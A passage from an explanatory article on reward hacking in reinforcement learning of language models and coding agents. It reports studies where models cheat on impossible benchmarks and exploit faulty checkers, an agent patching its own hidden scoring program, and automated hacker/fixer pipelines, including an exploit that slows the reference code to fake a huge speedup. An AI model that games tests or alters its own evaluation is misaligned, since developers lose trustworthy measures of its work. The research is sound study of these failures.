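One rewrite changed the evaluation itself. The hidden scoring program for one task crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair looks legitimate, but it means that the agent's code could affect the hidden scoring used to decide whether to keep that code. A harmful change could have affected the scoring in the same way.

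Other studies differ on whether more capable models hack less. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps, while AISI found no clear trend with capability in its hacking tests. CAISI's *Background* describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark problems impossible. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. These results are compatible because a stronger model is better at both honest solutions and exploits, and when no honest solution exists, its extra ability can only help it cheat.

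### Which errors training exploits

Arunkumar and colleagues also used their task of explaining access decisions to test which checker errors a model learns to exploit. The model has to name the features that determined each decision, such as the user's role, so they could calculate each explanation's quality exactly. They trained copies of the model against checkers with different faults. Before training, the explanations' true quality was 0.731.

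| What the checker did | True quality afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scored explanations exactly | 0.838 and 0.905 | Improvement |
| Required enough reasons, but ignored extra ones | 0.667 and 0.639 | The model listed too many reasons |
| Rewarded correct reasons, with no penalty for wrong ones | 0.692 | The model listed too many reasons |
| Checked only the decision | 0.714 | Training mostly stopped |
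| Misread each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | Slightly less improvement |
| Misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 | Quality fell |
| Misread each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | Quality fell |
| Used rules with one missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Confused similar features | 0.844 and 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Used a language model as judge | 0.865 | No clear harm |

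Where there are two figures, they come from two runs. The model exploited only the two checkers that overrated long lists of reasons. In one late example, it named eight features when only three had determined the result. Listing extra features is easy, so the model could find the exploit without knowing anything about the checker.

The checker with the missing rule was often wrong about the decision itself, but it did no clear harm. Training compares answers with one another, so a checker can give wrong scores and still teach the right lesson if it usually puts the better answer first. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure the selection error $s$, the chance that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations. If $u$ is the share of training steps that taught the model anything, the loss of quality compared with exact scoring was roughly

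$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

with $\beta = 1.81$ for checkers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.5$, the loss would be about 0.18 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with different software, they found an effect in the same direction, but smaller. The two values of $\beta$ fell to 0.57 and 0.18. All ten repeat runs with the checker that ignored extra reasons lost quality, seven of them by a clear margin, but the losses were less than half as large as before. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. The formula is therefore useful for ranking checkers, but not for predicting how much quality will be lost.

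Random errors could reduce quality as much as an exploit, but they were easier to notice because the checker's scores were low during training at the 15% and 30% error rates. The checker that ignored extra reasons gave an average score of 0.940 at the end of training, although true quality had fallen to 0.667.

A second language model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost almost no quality to the faulty checker when it started at 0.672. After more preparation had raised its starting quality to 0.764, it lost 0.087 with the same checker. This result suggests that weaker models are not always more prone to exploits. A model may need some competence before it can exploit an error. All the models in these experiments were small and did one kind of task, so larger provers and coding agents could behave differently.

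Once a model uses an exploit, training can quickly make it more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started with a model for which 56.2% of accepted answers were exploits. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, using 320 sampled answers in total, that share was 97.8%. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Five repetitions showed the same pattern. Training multiplied the odds that an accepted answer was an exploit by about 35, whereas repeated sampling would not have changed the share of exploits on any given problem. Because the model already used the exploit at the start, the experiment does not measure how long it takes to find one.

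Larger models don't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. At first, it was wrong about roughly 39% of the criteria it newly credited, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The pattern was the same for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The weak grader agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of judgments. A better grader agreed with the panel on 92%, and the gap between reward and quality was smaller.

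### Finding and fixing exploits automatically

Developers usually repair a checker after someone notices an exploit, but Zhong and colleagues tried to find exploits first. They told three language models to pass the tests of 1,968 tasks without doing the work, and the models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). Because the models were told to cheat, this figure doesn't estimate how often they would do so unprompted.

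The researchers then automated the repairs with three agents. A "hacker", which can read the checker's code, looks for a way to pass without solving the task. A "fixer" changes the checker to block it, and a "solver" then attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the system discards the repair. Fixers working on different tasks can share their repairs.

Zhong and colleagues ran this process on 100 KernelBench tasks, which all use the same checker. To test the repairs, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two sets of attacks, one following exploits that other researchers had published and one without any hints. An attack counted as successful if it got a reported speedup of at least 12 times.

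| Version of the checker | Attacks based on published exploits | Attacks without hints | Honest programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Final | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Final, before correction | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The automatic process produced the checker in the last row, which blocked every attack only by rejecting every honest program too. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, so nothing stopped the fixer from banning the function. Afterwards, they showed the fixer some of the honest programs that had failed and told it to relax the rules. They applied the same changes to the earlier versions, which explains the strange result in round 5. Before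 the changes, the round 5 version let through only 5% of the published exploits and none of the unhinted attacks.

Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and ran the same programs against every version of the checker. The final 0% therefore shows that these attacks no longer work, but an attacker who could respond to the new checker might find others. The threshold of 12 also excludes smaller false speedups, which would be enough to win a search in which honest programs are only twice as fast as PyTorch.

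The hacker was still finding new exploits when the process stopped after 14 rounds, long after all the test attacks had failed. One new exploit slowed down the reference instead of speeding up the candidate. The hacker's program searched the computer's memory for the reference and made it do extra calculations before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of the 49 unhinted attacks on that task used this method. The continued discovery of exploits is consistent with the prediction that repairing one error leaves others for the same search to find.

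A hacker's failure to find more exploits isn't strong evidence that a checker is safe. In a simpler version, where the hacker couldn't read the checker's code and fixers didn't share repairs, the process stopped after two rounds because the hacker could find nothing more. But 52% of the attacks based on published exploits still worked, and attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 without hints succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before the repairs.

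On Terminal Bench, where every task has its own tests, progress was slower:

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts accepted | 76% | 65% |

Here the process included a real solver, but the new tests still rejected honest work more often. In one task, the fixer added a check that compared an intermediate calculation with a reference. The check stopped agents from faking a success message, but it also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different method.

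Changing the tests cannot fix some of the tasks. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. In the isolated environment where the tests run, a securely erased file looks exactly the same as one that was only deleted.
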